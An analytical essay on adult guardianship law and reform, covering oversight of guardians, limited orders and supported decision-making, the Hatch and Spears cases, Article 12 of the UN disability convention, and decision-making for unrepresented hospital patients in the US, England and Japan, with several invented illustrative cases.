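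The 43 percent figure, like the Associated Press's figures from 1987, measures poor paperwork. The samples differ, so the figures cannot show a trend, but thirty years of new statutes had not solved the problem. In 2017, Texas legislators passed a bill to extend this kind of review, but the governor vetoed it.

Minnesota has gone furthest with automation. Its conservators enter their transactions online, and professional auditors examine the accounts. The chief justices' and court administrators' associations say other states tried to copy the system and failed, mostly for lack of money. The National Center for State Courts planned a different pilot, in which a financial monitoring company would watch protected people's accounts directly and report suspicious transactions to the court. This could catch a large cash withdrawal from Margaret's savings within days, instead of after the next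 annual account. It would be much less useful against her guardian's double billing, because regular payments to a guardian would not look suspicious.

Idaho has worked on a simpler idea, sorting cases by risk so that staff spend most of their time on the high-risk ones. That makes sense when money is short, but it requires knowing which facts predict abuse, and the data for finding out barely exist. Few states could tell the Senate committee how many people had guardians, let alone what kind of order each had. The usual national estimate of 1.3 million adult cases and $50 billion in assets comes from a few states with better records, and a 2007 project to collect proper figures stopped for lack of resources.

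Audits find problems, and in Nevada they have led some guardians to repay money. It is less certain whether they deter theft, because none of these projects compared guardians who expected an audit with similar guardians who did not. A state could test this cheaply by auditing a random half of its new cases each year and telling those guardians in advance.

### The adult's lawyer

A lawyer for the protected person can do several of these jobs, such as questioning the medical evidence, objecting to a fee or asking for a different guardian. States disagree over whether the lawyer should argue for what the client wants or for what the lawyer thinks best, as they do about lawyers for foster children.

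The argument that lawyers should represent their clients' wishes is stronger for adults than for children. The law presumes that an adult has capacity until a judge finds otherwise, so a lawyer who agrees before the hearing that the client needs a guardian has conceded the question the hearing is supposed to decide. The same problem can arise years later, when a client wants her rights back. The Senate committee found that some laws and guidelines leave room for her lawyer to decide that she still needs a guardian and to argue this in court.

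Supporters of a best-interests role worry about a client who insists she is fine while a new friend empties her account. If her lawyer wins, nobody may be left to stop him. That risk is a good reason for the judge to hear from someone else as well, but it doesn't justify leaving her without an advocate. South Carolina separated the two roles in 2017. The lawyer argues for the adult's expressed wishes, and a guardian ad litem investigates and advises the judge on the best outcome. If the adult cannot communicate, the lawyer must tell the court what efforts they made to communicate, and the judge decides whether the adult still needs independent counsel.

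Recent statutes mostly favour having lawyers argue for what the adult wants. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview* (2026) reports that Kansas required lawyers in 2025 to argue for the adult's wishes as far as they can reasonably discover them. Idaho adopted a client-directed role for lawyers in 2026, and similar bills were pending in Colorado and Kentucky that April.

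Some states have meanwhile narrowed the right to a lawyer. Utah created exceptions in 2025 for some adults with intellectual disabilities. Washington passed a law in 2026 limiting the right to adults who object to the petition. This saves money on cases that look uncontested, but someone with advanced dementia may not object because she does not understand what the petition would do. Alaska was considering a rule that would require adults to ask for a lawyer unless a court visitor or the judge saw a need for one.

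Maine had much the same rule, and Disability Rights Maine, an advocacy organisation, found that three-quarters of adults facing guardianship there from 2019 to 2021 had no appointed lawyer. Among people with developmental disabilities, nine in ten had none. In 2021, 56 percent of cases with a lawyer ended in full guardianship, compared with 76 percent of those without one. A third of cases with a lawyer ended with no guardianship, compared with 21 percent of the others. Part of the difference probably comes from the rule itself, since people able to ask for a lawyer are also more likely to be able to manage without a guardian. Pennsylvania's experiment is a little more persuasive because it compared counties. In four counties where a legal-aid organisation represented adults, courts used less restrictive arrangements significantly more often than in the rest of the state.

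### The burden on relatives

Every check also burdens guardians who have done nothing wrong. Margaret's daughter would have to list her mother's property, write a plan, keep receipts and explain the year's spending, all unpaid and while getting up at night. If her daughter decides this is too much, Margaret may get a professional guardian who charges by the hour or, once her money runs out, a public guardian with very little time for her.

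There is little direct evidence on how many relatives refuse for this reason, because courts do not count people who never apply. Clark County's experience suggests that ignorance was the more common problem there, and reminders and simpler forms are an obvious remedy. Excusing relatives altogether would go too far, because a system that watched only professionals would miss most of the guardians who fail to report. In Texas, most of the guardians who broke the reporting rules were relatives or friends. This doesn't mean they are worse than professionals. In a state like Pennsylvania, where 98 percent of guardians are lay people, they would account for most failures even if they behaved just as well as professionals.

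*The Future of Adult Guardianship* (Parker, 2026) describes 26 recommendations from Indiana's court task force, including training, a central website and a "sunset clause" that would end a guardian's authority if the guardian failed to file the report due every two years. The clause would get guardians' attention, but it could also leave a daughter unable to consent to her mother's operation because she had missed a deadline. A court would need to warn her first and have a replacement ready.

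For many families, lighter checks would protect the money nearly as well. Margaret's savings could go into a blocked account, with a monthly allowance for her daughter to spend on ordinary bills. The daughter would file a one-page report instead of a full accounting, and a visitor would come once a year. The visit matters most, because the daughter's most likely failing is not hiring a night carer, and a healthy bank balance would make that harder to notice.

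## Jenny Hatch, limited guardianship and supported decision-making

A court has less to check if it gives the guardian less power. A limited order transfers to the guardian only the decisions a person cannot manage. In supported decision-making, the person keeps the legal power to make every decision, while helpers explain the options and communicate the person's answer. American interest in supported decision-making grew quickly after a 2013 trial in Newport News, Virginia, that ended with a limited order.

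### A year in group homes

Margaret "Jenny" Hatch has Down syndrome and an IQ of about 50, according to the ABA Journal's *Woman with Down syndrome wins court case*. By 2012 she had worked in a thrift store for about five years, kept her own apartment and belonged to a church. That year she had a bicycle accident and needed somewhere to recover. Kelly Morris and Jim Talbert, friends who employed her at the store, took her in.

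After two and a half months the couple let a caseworker move Hatch to a group home. According to the Press Herald, they said they had believed this was the only way to get her a Medicaid waiver, which pays for help at home. She got the waiver and returned to them on 6 August. Two days later her mother and stepfather, Julia and Richard Ross, petitioned for guardianship.

They asked for full power, including over where she lived and her medical treatment, according to the National Resource Center for Supported Decision-Making's *Jenny Hatch Justice Project Trial Information*, a chronology by her legal team. The judge made a temporary order covering her visitors, health, education and residence, among other things. Hatch spent the next year in a series of group homes, away from her job and her church. Staff took her phone and laptop and would not let her see her friends. The lawyers who took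 up her case in February 2013 could at first meet her only if they promised not to discuss the case with her.

The trial lasted six days. The Japan Times' *Woman with Down syndrome wins rights case* (2013) explains that Judge David Pugh had to decide whether Hatch was incapacitated and, if so, who should be her guardian. Disability Scoop's *Woman With Down Syndrome Prevails In Guardianship Dispute* reports that he found she needed a guardian but that he had to take her wishes into account. On 2 August he appointed Morris and Talbert, the guardians she had wanted, for one year. They could make medical and safety decisions, and she kept all her other rights. *State Guardianship Laws and Supported Decision-Making in the United States* (Martinis et al., 2021) quotes his instruction that the couple assist her "in making and implementing decisions", so that she could manage without a guardian when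 the order expired.

Jonathan Martinis, who was Hatch's lawyer, and his co-author Peter Blanck, an expert witness for her, describe her as the first American to defeat a petition for permanent, full guardianship at trial because she used supported decision-making. They may well be right, but the judge found her incapacitated, and his order bound no other court. She also had unusually good evidence, since she had been running her own life for years. The arrangement was also awkward because Morris and Talbert both employed and housed her, so she could have lost her job and home if she fell out with them.

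### A limited order for Daniel

In an invented case, Daniel, 34, suffered a brain injury in a motorcycle crash. He works mornings in a warehouse and rents a flat. He has $300,000 in compensation, and last year he sent $9,000 of it to a woman he knows only online. He forgets his epilepsy tablets and has twice left a pan burning on the stove. His brother asks a court for full guardianship.

A judge who wants to remove as few rights as possible needs evidence about each kind of decision, which a diagnosis or memory score doesn't provide. An occupational therapist could watch Daniel cook, go through his bank statements with him, and ask him what would happen if he stopped taking his tablets. Where he has trouble, the therapist tries a remedy for a couple of months. The court then transfers to a guardian only the decisions he still can't manage.

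| Area | What Daniel can do | What the therapist tries | What the court transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Budgets his wages, but does not recognise a fraud | Bank alerts, and a talk with his brother before any large payment; he sends another $2,000 anyway | The compensation, to a conservator; he keeps his wages |
| Medicine | Knows why he needs the tablets, but forgets them | A pill dispenser with an alarm, which works | Nothing |
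| Housing | Pays the rent and wants to stay | A switch that cuts off the stove, which works | Nothing |
| Contact | Knows whom he likes | An explanation of how romance frauds work, which he rejects | Nothing |

The brother would probably like the judge to forbid contact between Daniel and the woman. But the harm she does is financial, and the conservator can stop most of it while Daniel goes on writing to her. If she turned up and threatened him, the judge could make an order against her.

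Daniel might have enough capacity to sign a power of attorney over the compensation, which would avoid guardianship. But he could revoke it on the day she asked for more, whereas he could not revoke a court order on his own.

The order should lapse after a year unless somebody proves that Daniel still needs it. If he had to prove his own recovery instead, he would have to find a lawyer while someone else controlled most of his money. Before the year ends, the therapist tests him again and the conservator reports on what he has learned to handle. Perhaps the judge then releases $20,000 to see how he manages.

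This exercise would help Margaret, the invented widow with advanced dementia, less because she could probably keep few legal powers. Someone would still have to try a night carer or a move into her daughter's spare room before a judge approved the nursing home.

### The 2017 uniform act

The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, a model law that Maine and Washington have adopted, turns much of this into rules. The National Guardianship Network's *Fourth National Guardianship Summit* (2021) lists the main ones. Daniel's brother would have to tell the court which less restrictive alternatives he had tried, or explain why if he had tried none. The judge could not appoint a guardian if a less restrictive alternative would meet Daniel's needs, and could not take away his right to marry, vote or choose his visitors without specific findings. The judge could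 also approve a single transaction without appointing anyone. Daniel's lawyer would have to argue for what Daniel wants.

The act defines "less restrictive alternative" broadly. A bill in the Colorado General Assembly has a similar definition, which includes supported decision-making, technology such as Daniel's pill dispenser, and a representative payee, who receives someone's benefits and spends them on that person's needs.

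Other rules address what happened to Hatch. A guardian who fears that a relative or existing friend will cause significant harm can keep that person away for no more than seven business days without a court order. A protected person who wants to end a guardianship needs only enough evidence to raise the question. The guardianship then ends unless somebody proves by clear and convincing evidence that it is still justified.

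Delegates at the 2021 summit, who included judges, guardians and disability advocates, wanted to go further and voted for states to abolish plenary guardianship. They also wanted judges to refuse any guardianship without clear and convincing evidence that supported decision-making is not feasible.

### Why judges still grant full orders

Martinis et al. counted 31 of the 51 American jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) that by 2021 required courts to impose the least restrictive form of guardianship. The older studies they cite suggest that judges rarely did so. Lauren Lisi and colleagues found in 1994 that 87 percent of the guardianships they reviewed in ten states covered every decision. Pamela Teaster and colleagues found that more than 90 percent did in a 2007 sample. Dorothy Millar and Adelle Renzaglia found that 46 percent of the young adults with disabilities they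 studied in Michigan had limited orders, but that these gave guardians nearly as much power as full orders.

These samples are old, and none represents the whole country. Japan keeps better records. At the end of 2025 it had 180,828 people under full guardianship, 58,162 in a middle category and 18,078 in the lightest one, so about 70 percent were under full guardianship.

Part of the explanation is that hearings are short. In the ten-state study, most lasted fifteen minutes or less and a quarter lasted less than five, too little time to go through Daniel's money, medicine, housing and friends.

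The medical evidence is also often useless for this purpose. In 2007, Jennifer Moye and colleagues examined 298 guardianship files for older adults in three states. Clinicians' reports averaged 83 words in Massachusetts and 781 in Colorado. Colorado's judges limited about a third of their orders, while judges in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania hardly ever did. Colorado had also reformed its statute more thoroughly, so the longer reports may not be the cause. Still, a judge would struggle to list what a person can still do if the doctor has written only "dementia, poor judgment".

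Families and their lawyers have their own reasons to want a full order. A hospital or bank will accept it without asking which powers it includes. A daughter who has power only over her mother's money must go back to court, and probably pay a lawyer again, when her mother needs an operation. Lawrence Frolik, a law professor who favours limited guardianship, acknowledged in 2002 that judges find full orders easier and expect many people to decline anyway. That expectation is reasonable for Margaret, but it is a poor reason to give a guardian full power over Daniel, whose condition is stable, or Hatch, who was still learning.

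Some families never hear of an alternative to guardianship. J. Matt Jameson and colleagues asked parents and guardians in 2015 who had first suggested guardianship, and the most common answer was school staff.

### Britney Spears's conservatorship

In February 2008, after the singer Britney Spears, then 26, had twice been in hospital for psychiatric care, a Los Angeles court put her father, Jamie Spears, in charge of her personal life and, together with a lawyer, her money. The arrangement began as temporary but lasted almost fourteen years, during which she released four albums, judged a television talent show and headlined in Las Vegas for four years.

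Britney Spears told a judge in June 2021 that her managers had made her perform against her will. She also said she wanted another child, but the people in charge of her would not let her see a doctor to remove her contraceptive device. She had not known that she could ask the court to end the conservatorship. Her father denied mistreating her and said he had rescued her from people who were exploiting her. The judge let her choose her own lawyer in July, suspended her father in September and ended the conservatorship in November.

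Her family had real grounds for alarm in 2008, and dancing well in front of thousands of people doesn't prove that someone can manage a fortune. But if the danger was that hangers-on would take her money, a conservator for her finances could have dealt with it without any power over her contraception. Her earnings paid her father, his lawyers and her own court-appointed lawyer, so few of the people around her gained by asking whether she still needed them. If the conservatorship had had limited powers and an end date, someone would have had to justify it again after her first successful tour.

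Zoe Brennan-Krohn, a disability-rights lawyer, testified to a Senate committee that September and quoted a congressman's complaint from the 1980s that a typical person under guardianship "has fewer rights than the typical convicted felon". California passed a supported decision-making law the following year. Its text, which VCBA (2023) reproduces, describes the practice as a way to "strengthen the capacity" of an adult with a disability, and so treats capacity as something that can improve with help.

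### Article 12 and the unconscious patient

The 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities challenges guardianship more fundamentally. Article 12 recognises that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". It requires states to provide the support people need to exercise that capacity. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and prevent undue influence. Measures must be proportionate, apply for the shortest time possible and undergo regular independent review.

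That list seems to describe Daniel's order. But the committee that monitors the treaty took a much stricter view in its General Comment No. 1 (2014). It distinguished legal capacity, the power to hold rights and make legally effective choices, from mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills. The committee held that a state may never remove someone's legal capacity because those skills are poor, even for a single decision. In its view, states must therefore replace substitute decision-making with support, and adding support alongside guardianship is not enough.

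Several governments, including those of Canada and Australia, had declared when they ratified the treaty that they understood it to allow substitute decision-making in some circumstances. These declarations matter because a general comment does not bind states. In 2014 the Essex Autonomy Project, a research group at the University of Essex, concluded that Article 12 does not require states to abolish substitute decision-making, though the group thought English law gave too little weight to people's wishes.

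Critics often begin with a patient in a coma, who cannot decide however much support she has. The committee answers that if real efforts to discover what a person wants have failed, others should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests. Someone else still makes the decision, so this looks very like substituted judgment. It is also as hard to apply to someone like Joseph Saikewicz, who never had capacity.

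The committee can reply to the charge that it only changed the name by pointing out that most people under guardianship are not in comas. A rule for the few who cannot express any will should not apply to Hatch, who could say where she wanted to live.

The harder cases involve people who express a clear wish that may not be their own, or that conflicts with their long-held values. The psychiatrist George Szmukler points out that "will" and "preferences" can diverge. A woman who has always been careful with money may want to give away her house during a manic episode. Respecting that preference means overriding her will, and the treaty doesn't rank the two. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in 2015 that the committee's reading could leave people like her without treatment or protection when they most need it.

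Under the general comment, a court could not use Daniel's brain injury as grounds for taking control of his compensation against his will. It could offer him advice, and the police could pursue the woman for fraud as they would for any victim. He would be freer, but he might well lose the $300,000. Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on whether disabled adults should have the same right as everyone else to make a ruinous mistake, and the committee thinks they should. However, Daniel's injury may prevent him from learning from being defrauded as most adults can, so a narrow, time-limited order seems better for him.

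### Supported decision-making agreements

Texas passed the first American statute on supported decision-making agreements in 2015, and eleven jurisdictions had recognised the practice by 2021. A typical agreement names the supporters and lists the areas in which the person wants help. A supporter may then collect medical records, come along to the bank or explain a lease in plain words, but the person signs the lease. In Maryland the person can cancel the agreement at any time, even orally.

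Texas, Delaware and the District of Columbia require a standard written form, or something close to it, for supported decision-making, while Missouri and Nevada do not. A form helps a doctor who needs to know the role of the person accompanying a patient. Requiring one may also exclude people who already get good help from a relative without a written agreement. The District's public schools introduce supported decision-making early and offer disabled students an agreement about their education when they turn eighteen.

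No court oversees a supported decision-making agreement, so nobody audits the supporter. A persuasive supporter can make the decision and let the person announce it. A Florida bill tried to reduce this risk by disqualifying landlords, some paid service providers and anyone against whom the person had obtained a protective order, according to a staff analysis published by the Florida Senate. If Hatch had been paying rent to Morris and Talbert, a rule like that would have disqualified the two people she trusted most.

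### Reform in Ireland, Colombia and Japan

Ireland ended adult wardship in April 2023, when its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 came into force. Wardship, under an 1871 statute, took away practically all of a person's legal power. The new law offers three levels of help. At the first, an assistant explains the choices and the person decides. At the second, a co-decision-maker decides jointly with the person under a registered agreement. If neither will work, a court can appoint a representative to make specified decisions. The courts had to review more than two thousand adult wards and release them from wardship. Under this law, Daniel could choose a co-decision-maker for his compensation. The third level is still substitute decision-making, however, so Ireland has not done what the UN committee asks.

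Colombia came closer in 2019, when its Law 1996 abolished interdiction, the local form of guardianship, for disabled adults. This removed the power to override someone like Hatch. Disabled adults can now make support agreements lasting up to five years. A judge can still assign a supporter to someone who is absolutely unable to express any wish, such as a patient in a coma, and that supporter acts on the best interpretation of the person's will.

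In October 2022 the UN committee told Japan to change its Civil Code and end substitute decision-making. Japan's parliament enacted a major guardianship reform on 17 June 2026, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Enacts Bill Overhauling Guardianship System*. Under the old law, someone who constantly lacked capacity could have only a full guardian, who stayed until the person recovered or died. A family might seek a guardian so that a widow with dementia could inherit her share of her husband's estate, and find that the guardian remained for the rest of her life.

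The new law replaces the three categories with a single one, called assistance. A family court will give an assistant power over named acts, such as dividing that estate, if the person's judgment is insufficient, the person consents and the power is needed. The court can end the arrangement once the need has passed, even if the person has not recovered. It can also replace an assistant who never visits, even if the assistant has not stolen anything. These details come from *成年後見制度に関する制度改正の状況について* (2026), a briefing by Japan's Ministry of Justice. The law must take effect by December 2028.

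There is an exception for people who constantly lack capacity. After hearing from at least two doctors, a court can appoint a "specified assistant" with power to cancel any of the important property transactions listed in the code. The upper house's legal committee asked the government to reserve this for cases of real need, citing Article 12. It also asked for stronger consumer protection, because full guardians will lose their current power to cancel almost any purchase. People already under full guardianship will mostly stay on the old terms unless someone applies to change or end them, so little may change in the first few years.

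### What outcome studies have measured

In 2013, Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell looked for evidence on supported decision-making and found very little about how it works in practice. They worried that supporters could manipulate people as easily as guardians can, with less oversight. Eight years later, Martinis et al., who are advocates of the practice, were still calling for randomised trials.

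Most of the direct evidence comes from small pilots. In a Massachusetts project that began in 2014, nine adults with intellectual disabilities made supported decision-making agreements. Outside evaluators found no abuse, and found that the adults were generally satisfied and that their supporters respected their choices. An earlier project in South Australia, with about two dozen participants, also reported more confidence and wider support networks. These results are encouraging for projects that choose willing participants and train their supporters. But even if one supporter in twenty were dishonest, a pilot with nine people, each with one supporter, would have a 63 percent chance of including no dishonest supporters (0.95⁹).

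Advocates also argue that supported decision-making should increase self-determination, and that disabled people with more self-determination tend to have better jobs, more independence and a higher quality of life. The link between self-determination and these outcomes is partly a correlation, since people with milder disabilities find both jobs and choices easier to get. Martinis et al. cite some stronger studies, but these test programmes other than supported decision-making. One is a randomised study of a programme to build self-determination among foster youth in special education, and another evaluates a course that teaches women with intellectual disabilities to resist abuse. Hamilton (2023), in *Supported Decision-making as an Alternative to Guardianship*, writes that initial research "demonstrates the model's benefits", which overstates what the pilots can show.

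A useful trial would recruit people whose families were about to petition for guardianship and randomly offer half of them a trained facilitator and help with a supported decision-making agreement. Researchers would follow both groups for several years, count money lost and hospital admissions, and ask people whether they lived where they wanted to. The trial should include older people with dementia, because most of the pilots have involved younger adults with intellectual disabilities, whose abilities are stable or improving. It should also record how many people could not name anyone they would want as a supporter.

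## Unrepresented patients in California and England

Some people have nobody to name as a supporter, and if they lose capacity, a hospital has nobody to ask about their treatment. The American Geriatrics Society now calls such patients "unrepresented", according to Guideline Central's *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Older Adults* (2024). An unrepresented patient lacks capacity for the decision, has left no instructions that cover it, and has no surrogate. The society used to say "unbefriended", which was misleading because some of these patients have friends whom the law does not recognise as surrogates.

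Many unrepresented patients have outlived a spouse and siblings or fallen out with their children. Some are homeless or have family only abroad. Others are unrepresented because of state law. Michigan, for example, does not automatically let a spouse or adult child make medical decisions, so a married man who never signed the right form may need a court to appoint his wife. Some patients are unrepresented only briefly. Hirschel and Smetanka (2022) point out that hospitals often assess capacity soon after admission, when the patient may be at their worst and an infection or dehydration can cause temporary confusion.

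Douglas White, an intensive-care doctor, and his colleagues made the best-known counts of unrepresented patients. In 2006 they reported that 49 of 303 intensive-care patients (16 percent) at one West Coast hospital had neither capacity nor a surrogate at any point in their stay. A year later they reported that such patients accounted for about 5 percent of intensive-care deaths at seven hospitals. The share ranged from zero at some hospitals to 27 percent at another, so the 16 percent figure should not be applied to hospitals in general.

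*AGS Position Statement* (Farrell, Widera and colleagues, 2016) repeats a 2003 estimate that 3 to 4 percent of people in long-term care are unrepresented. Among roughly 1.3 million American nursing-home residents, that would be 39,000 to 52,000 people. *Improving care for unrepresented older adults* (I.M. Matters, 2025) gives a newer estimate of 70,000 to 330,000 unrepresented older Americans. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, so the estimate is a poor basis for deciding how many guardians or advocates to pay for.

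### Walter's feeding tube

In an invented case, Walter, who is 79 and lives alone, has a stroke and is found by a neighbour. The emergency doctors treat him without anyone's consent, because the law presumes that a patient who cannot answer would want urgent treatment. Three days later he is out of danger, but he cannot speak and cannot swallow safely. A thin tube through his nose feeds him for now. The doctors need consent to replace it with a tube through the wall of his stomach, which could stay in for years.

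A social worker looks for someone who can give consent on Walter's behalf. She goes through his wallet and phone, and calls his landlord, his pharmacy and his old union. After a week she has found two people. His sister in Oregon has not spoken to him since 1994 and does not want to be involved. His neighbour Ray, who plays chess with him on Thursdays, remembers Walter saying that a friend on a feeding tube would be better off dead, but both men had had a few beers at the time.

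Farrell and colleagues want hospitals to consider "non-traditional" surrogates like Ray, and many states include close friends on their lists of surrogates. But Ray is willing only to tell the doctors what he knows and does not want to make the decision, so Walter is still unrepresented.

The doctor could decide that afternoon. She knows better than anyone how likely Walter is to swallow again, and she has a professional duty to him. But she would be approving her own recommendation, for a hospital that needs the bed, without having to explain the alternatives to anyone outside her team. For this sort of reason, several states forbid doctors to act as surrogates, but it happens anyway. In the seven hospitals White studied, doctors considered limiting life support for 37 unrepresented patients. The intensive-care team decided 30 of those cases, alone or with one other doctor. The hospital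 reviewed six in advance, and a court reviewed one.

A committee might take a few days. Arkansas lets the attending doctor decide after consulting the institution's ethics officials. The Veterans Administration lets doctors make simpler decisions, but its procedures get stricter as decisions get more complex. A committee that may include a member of the public reviews any proposal to withhold life support. A committee would question Walter's doctor and hear from Ray, but most of its members would be the doctor's colleagues.

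Appointing a guardian usually takes weeks, which Walter spends in a hospital bed. *Current State Assessment of the Inpatient Guardianship Process* examined 99 guardianship applications in 2022 at three University of Washington hospitals. Harborview, which serves the most poor patients of the three, made 82 of them. The stays were long and costly, and the conference abstract reports many complications and frequent use of restraints at Harborview. Patients who need guardians are often already very ill, so the wait does not explain all of this. Nursing homes sometimes insist on a guardian too. Raymond (2023), in *The Hospital to Guardianship Pipeline*, describes "Hazel", an 89-year-old with a mended hip whom every local nursing home refused to admit without one.

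An Indianapolis hospital trained volunteers as a cheaper kind of guardian. A lawyer supervised them, and each generally took one patient at a time. Of the first 50 patients, three regained capacity and left guardianship. Fifteen died, all with do-not-resuscitate orders and all but one with a comfort-focused care plan. This may well have been good care for dying people, but Rebecca Fierle's clients in Florida had do-not-resuscitate orders too, so it matters how the volunteers found out what each patient wanted.

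### California's nursing-home teams

Suppose Walter moves to a Californian nursing home, where a doctor wants to prescribe him an antipsychotic drug because he shouts at night. In 1992 California's legislature decided that going to court over every such treatment was too slow. Section 1418.8 of the Health and Safety Code lets a team at the home consent to treatment for a resident who lacks capacity and has nobody with legal authority to decide.

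The resident's doctor first determines that he lacks capacity and that no surrogate is available. The team must include that doctor and a nurse responsible for the resident. Before it approves a treatment, it reviews:

- the resident's condition and the reason for the treatment
- what he wants, as far as anyone can discover by talking to him, reading his records and asking family or friends
- how long the treatment would last, and what would probably happen with and without it
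- the alternatives.

The team must review the treatment at least every three months. In an emergency, staff can act before the team meets, but if they use restraints, the team must meet within a week.

As enacted, the statute required a "patient representative" on the team only "where practicable". One doctor could therefore find Walter incapable, propose the drug and sit with colleagues from the same home on the team that approved it, and nobody had to tell Walter. An appeal court nevertheless upheld the statute in *Rains v. Belshé* (1995), largely because residents need routine care promptly and court proceedings delay it.

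California Advocates for Nursing Home Reform, a campaign group, challenged the statute again in 2013. Its best argument was that residents who are not told that a doctor has found them incapable cannot dispute the finding, and doctors sometimes get it wrong. In 2015 a trial judge agreed that the lack of notice was unconstitutional. He also barred teams from authorising antipsychotic drugs or making most end-of-life decisions.

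The state appealed, and in 2019 the Court of Appeal upheld the statute by interpreting it to require more protections (*California Advocates for Nursing Home Reform v. Smith*). The home must tell the resident, orally and in writing, that the doctor has found that he lacks capacity and has no surrogate, what treatment the doctor proposes, and that he can ask a court to review the decision. Except in an emergency, the team must include a patient representative who is independent of the home. With those safeguards, teams could again make decisions about antipsychotics and end-of-life care.

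Requiring an independent representative does little good if nobody will do the job, so California's legislature created the Office of the Long-Term Care Patient Representative within the state's Department of Aging in 2021. The office provides a representative for long-term care residents who have no suitable friend or relative. Ray could be Walter's representative, since Ray would not have to take sole responsibility for the decision.

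The representative can ask whether Walter shouts because he is in pain, and whether anyone has tried leaving a light on. If the representative objects and the rest of the team disagrees, someone still has to go to court, and Walter probably can't. The notice is most useful to residents who were wrongly found incapable, because a resident who cannot understand it benefits only if someone else reads it and acts.

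### The English advocate

In England the doctor would decide about Walter's feeding tube, but usually only after an Independent Mental Capacity Advocate, who does not work for the hospital, had investigated. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 created these advocates, who have worked in England since 2007. Local authorities pay for the service, and patients are not charged.

A hospital must instruct an advocate if a patient lacks capacity, has nobody suitable to consult except paid carers, and faces "serious medical treatment". Regulations define this as giving, stopping or withholding treatment where either the benefits and burdens or the choice between treatments is finely balanced, or where the consequences are likely to be serious. Walter's tube would qualify. He would also need an advocate if the plan were to keep him in hospital for more than 28 days or in a care home for more than eight weeks.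 Health and local authorities can also choose to instruct an advocate for a care review or a safeguarding inquiry. An advocate is not required if the patient has an attorney with power over the decision, or if treatment cannot wait.

The advocate can see Walter in private and copy relevant parts of his medical and social-care records. She talks to his nurses and to Ray, then writes the hospital a report on what staff did to help Walter take part in the decision, what he would probably want, and what the alternatives are. She can suggest a second medical opinion. The doctor must take the report into account when deciding what is in Walter's best interests, but may disagree with it. The advocate can then use the complaints procedure or, if that fails, try to take the case to the Court of Protection.

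The advocate informs the decision but does not make it. Advocacy is quicker than guardianship, leaves Walter's legal rights intact, and ends when the decision has been made. Its value depends on the doctor being willing to change her mind and on the hospital making the referral. If the hospital considers Ray suitable to consult, Walter gets no advocate, even though Ray knows less about Walter's views on dying than about his chess.

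The Department of Health's annual reports show that eligible referrals rose from about 5,300 in the first year to about 11,900 in the fifth, 2011–12. More of them concerned where someone should live than serious medical treatment. In 2014 a House of Lords committee called for wider use of advocates and for people to be able to refer themselves, because waiting for an official to do it caused damaging delays.

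Meeting the patient can change the decision. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a hospital asked the Court of Protection for permission to amputate the infected foot of a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness. He lacked capacity but firmly refused, and doctors expected him to die without the operation. The judge, Peter Jackson, went to the hospital to talk to him and then refused permission. He thought the man's wishes and religious beliefs were a real part of who he was, as was his illness. A committee that only read the man's chart would probably have approved the amputation despite his refusal.

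### Petitions from Chicago hospitals

American hospitals can also ask a court for a guardian, and some do so even when the patient already has someone to represent them. A Chicago Tribune investigation, *You're going to wish that doesn't happen to you* (Hoerner, Gutowski and Schencker, 2025), found 369 such petitions in six Illinois counties between January 2023 and June 2024. The University of Chicago Medical Center filed 68 and Northwestern Memorial 35. Rush, another large hospital, filed six, and Loyola filed none. Differences in patients may explain some of that gap, but Loyola has presumably found other ways to discharge people.

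Gary Ellis, a 69-year-old retired bus driver, was admitted to Northwestern after a fall in April 2023. By mid-May, his family says, the hospital was pressing them to accept a nursing facility because his insurance had stopped paying. His son, Gary Brown, was still visiting nursing homes when a judge approved a temporary state guardian. Brown filed a handwritten motion asking the judge to appoint him instead, saying that his father had visitors almost every day. Ellis died two weeks later. Staff had called the state guardian during his last night but had not called his son.

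Derrell Collier already held his mother's power of attorney for health care when another hospital petitioned for a public guardian for her. The hospital wrote that her family "refuses to participate" in discharge planning, and dropped the case once Collier found her another place. Brian Sivley, a 36-year-old with physical disabilities, wanted to go home to his first apartment. Northwestern petitioned after a doctor found that he could not appreciate the risks of going home, and Sivley spent a year getting his rights back. The case ended after he signed a power of attorney naming a former teacher as his agent, which raises the question of why nobody had helped him do that at the start.

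These three men's cases were disputes over discharge, not cases of patients who had no one, and guardianship gave the hospital someone else to deal with. Nearly a third of the patients went to nursing homes with an average federal rating of one star, the lowest possible. At least 39 percent were Black, compared with about 22 percent of Cook County's population, although a fairer comparison would be with the hospitals' own patients.

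The hospitals declined to discuss individual cases. They have a real problem when a patient no longer needs hospital care and relatives cannot agree on where else the patient should go. Northwestern also stressed that petitions are rare, putting them at "0.000175%" of more than 200,000 patients discharged in a year. That works out to less than one patient, so it presumably meant 0.0175 percent, or about 35 people.

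The Illinois General Assembly responded with *Public Act 104-0547*, which the governor signed on 10 July 2026 (Kornicki, *The hospital called the court*, 2026). A hospital that nominates a private professional guardian must now state under oath how it tried to reach the patient's close relatives and any agent under a power of attorney, and must notify the public guardian. The private guardian must disclose fees, have no financial interest in businesses that deal with the estate, and estimate how long the patient's money will last.

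The affidavit would not have helped Gary Ellis, because it applies only to petitions that nominate a private guardian, and his guardian was the state. Hoerner and Gutowski report in *New safeguards approved for Illinois hospitals' adult guardianship cases* that most of the patients in the investigation had little money and also went to the state guardian, and that only seven of the guardianships, about 2 percent, were limited. An earlier version of the bill required private guardians to attest that they had met the person before appointment. The final text allows them to meet "as soon as feasible" afterwards, which may be after the patient has left for the nursing home. Extending the affidavit to every hospital petition would be an easy improvement.

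### New York and Michigan

A case from New York shows what can happen to people under guardianship when nobody is nearby to object. Jake Pearson of ProPublica spent a year investigating the companies that act as guardians for people without available family. *It's completely unconstitutional* (Kornicki, 2026) retells the case of Judith Zbiegniewicz, who had depression and anxiety and was about to lose the family home in Queens after her father's death. Social services, not a hospital, brought her case to court in 2010. She had $459.88 in the bank and at first welcomed the help. Pearson found that she then spent years in apartments with rats and bedbugs while the company acting as her guardian collected a monthly fee. New York City had more than 17,000 people under guardianship and little more than a dozen judges to oversee them.

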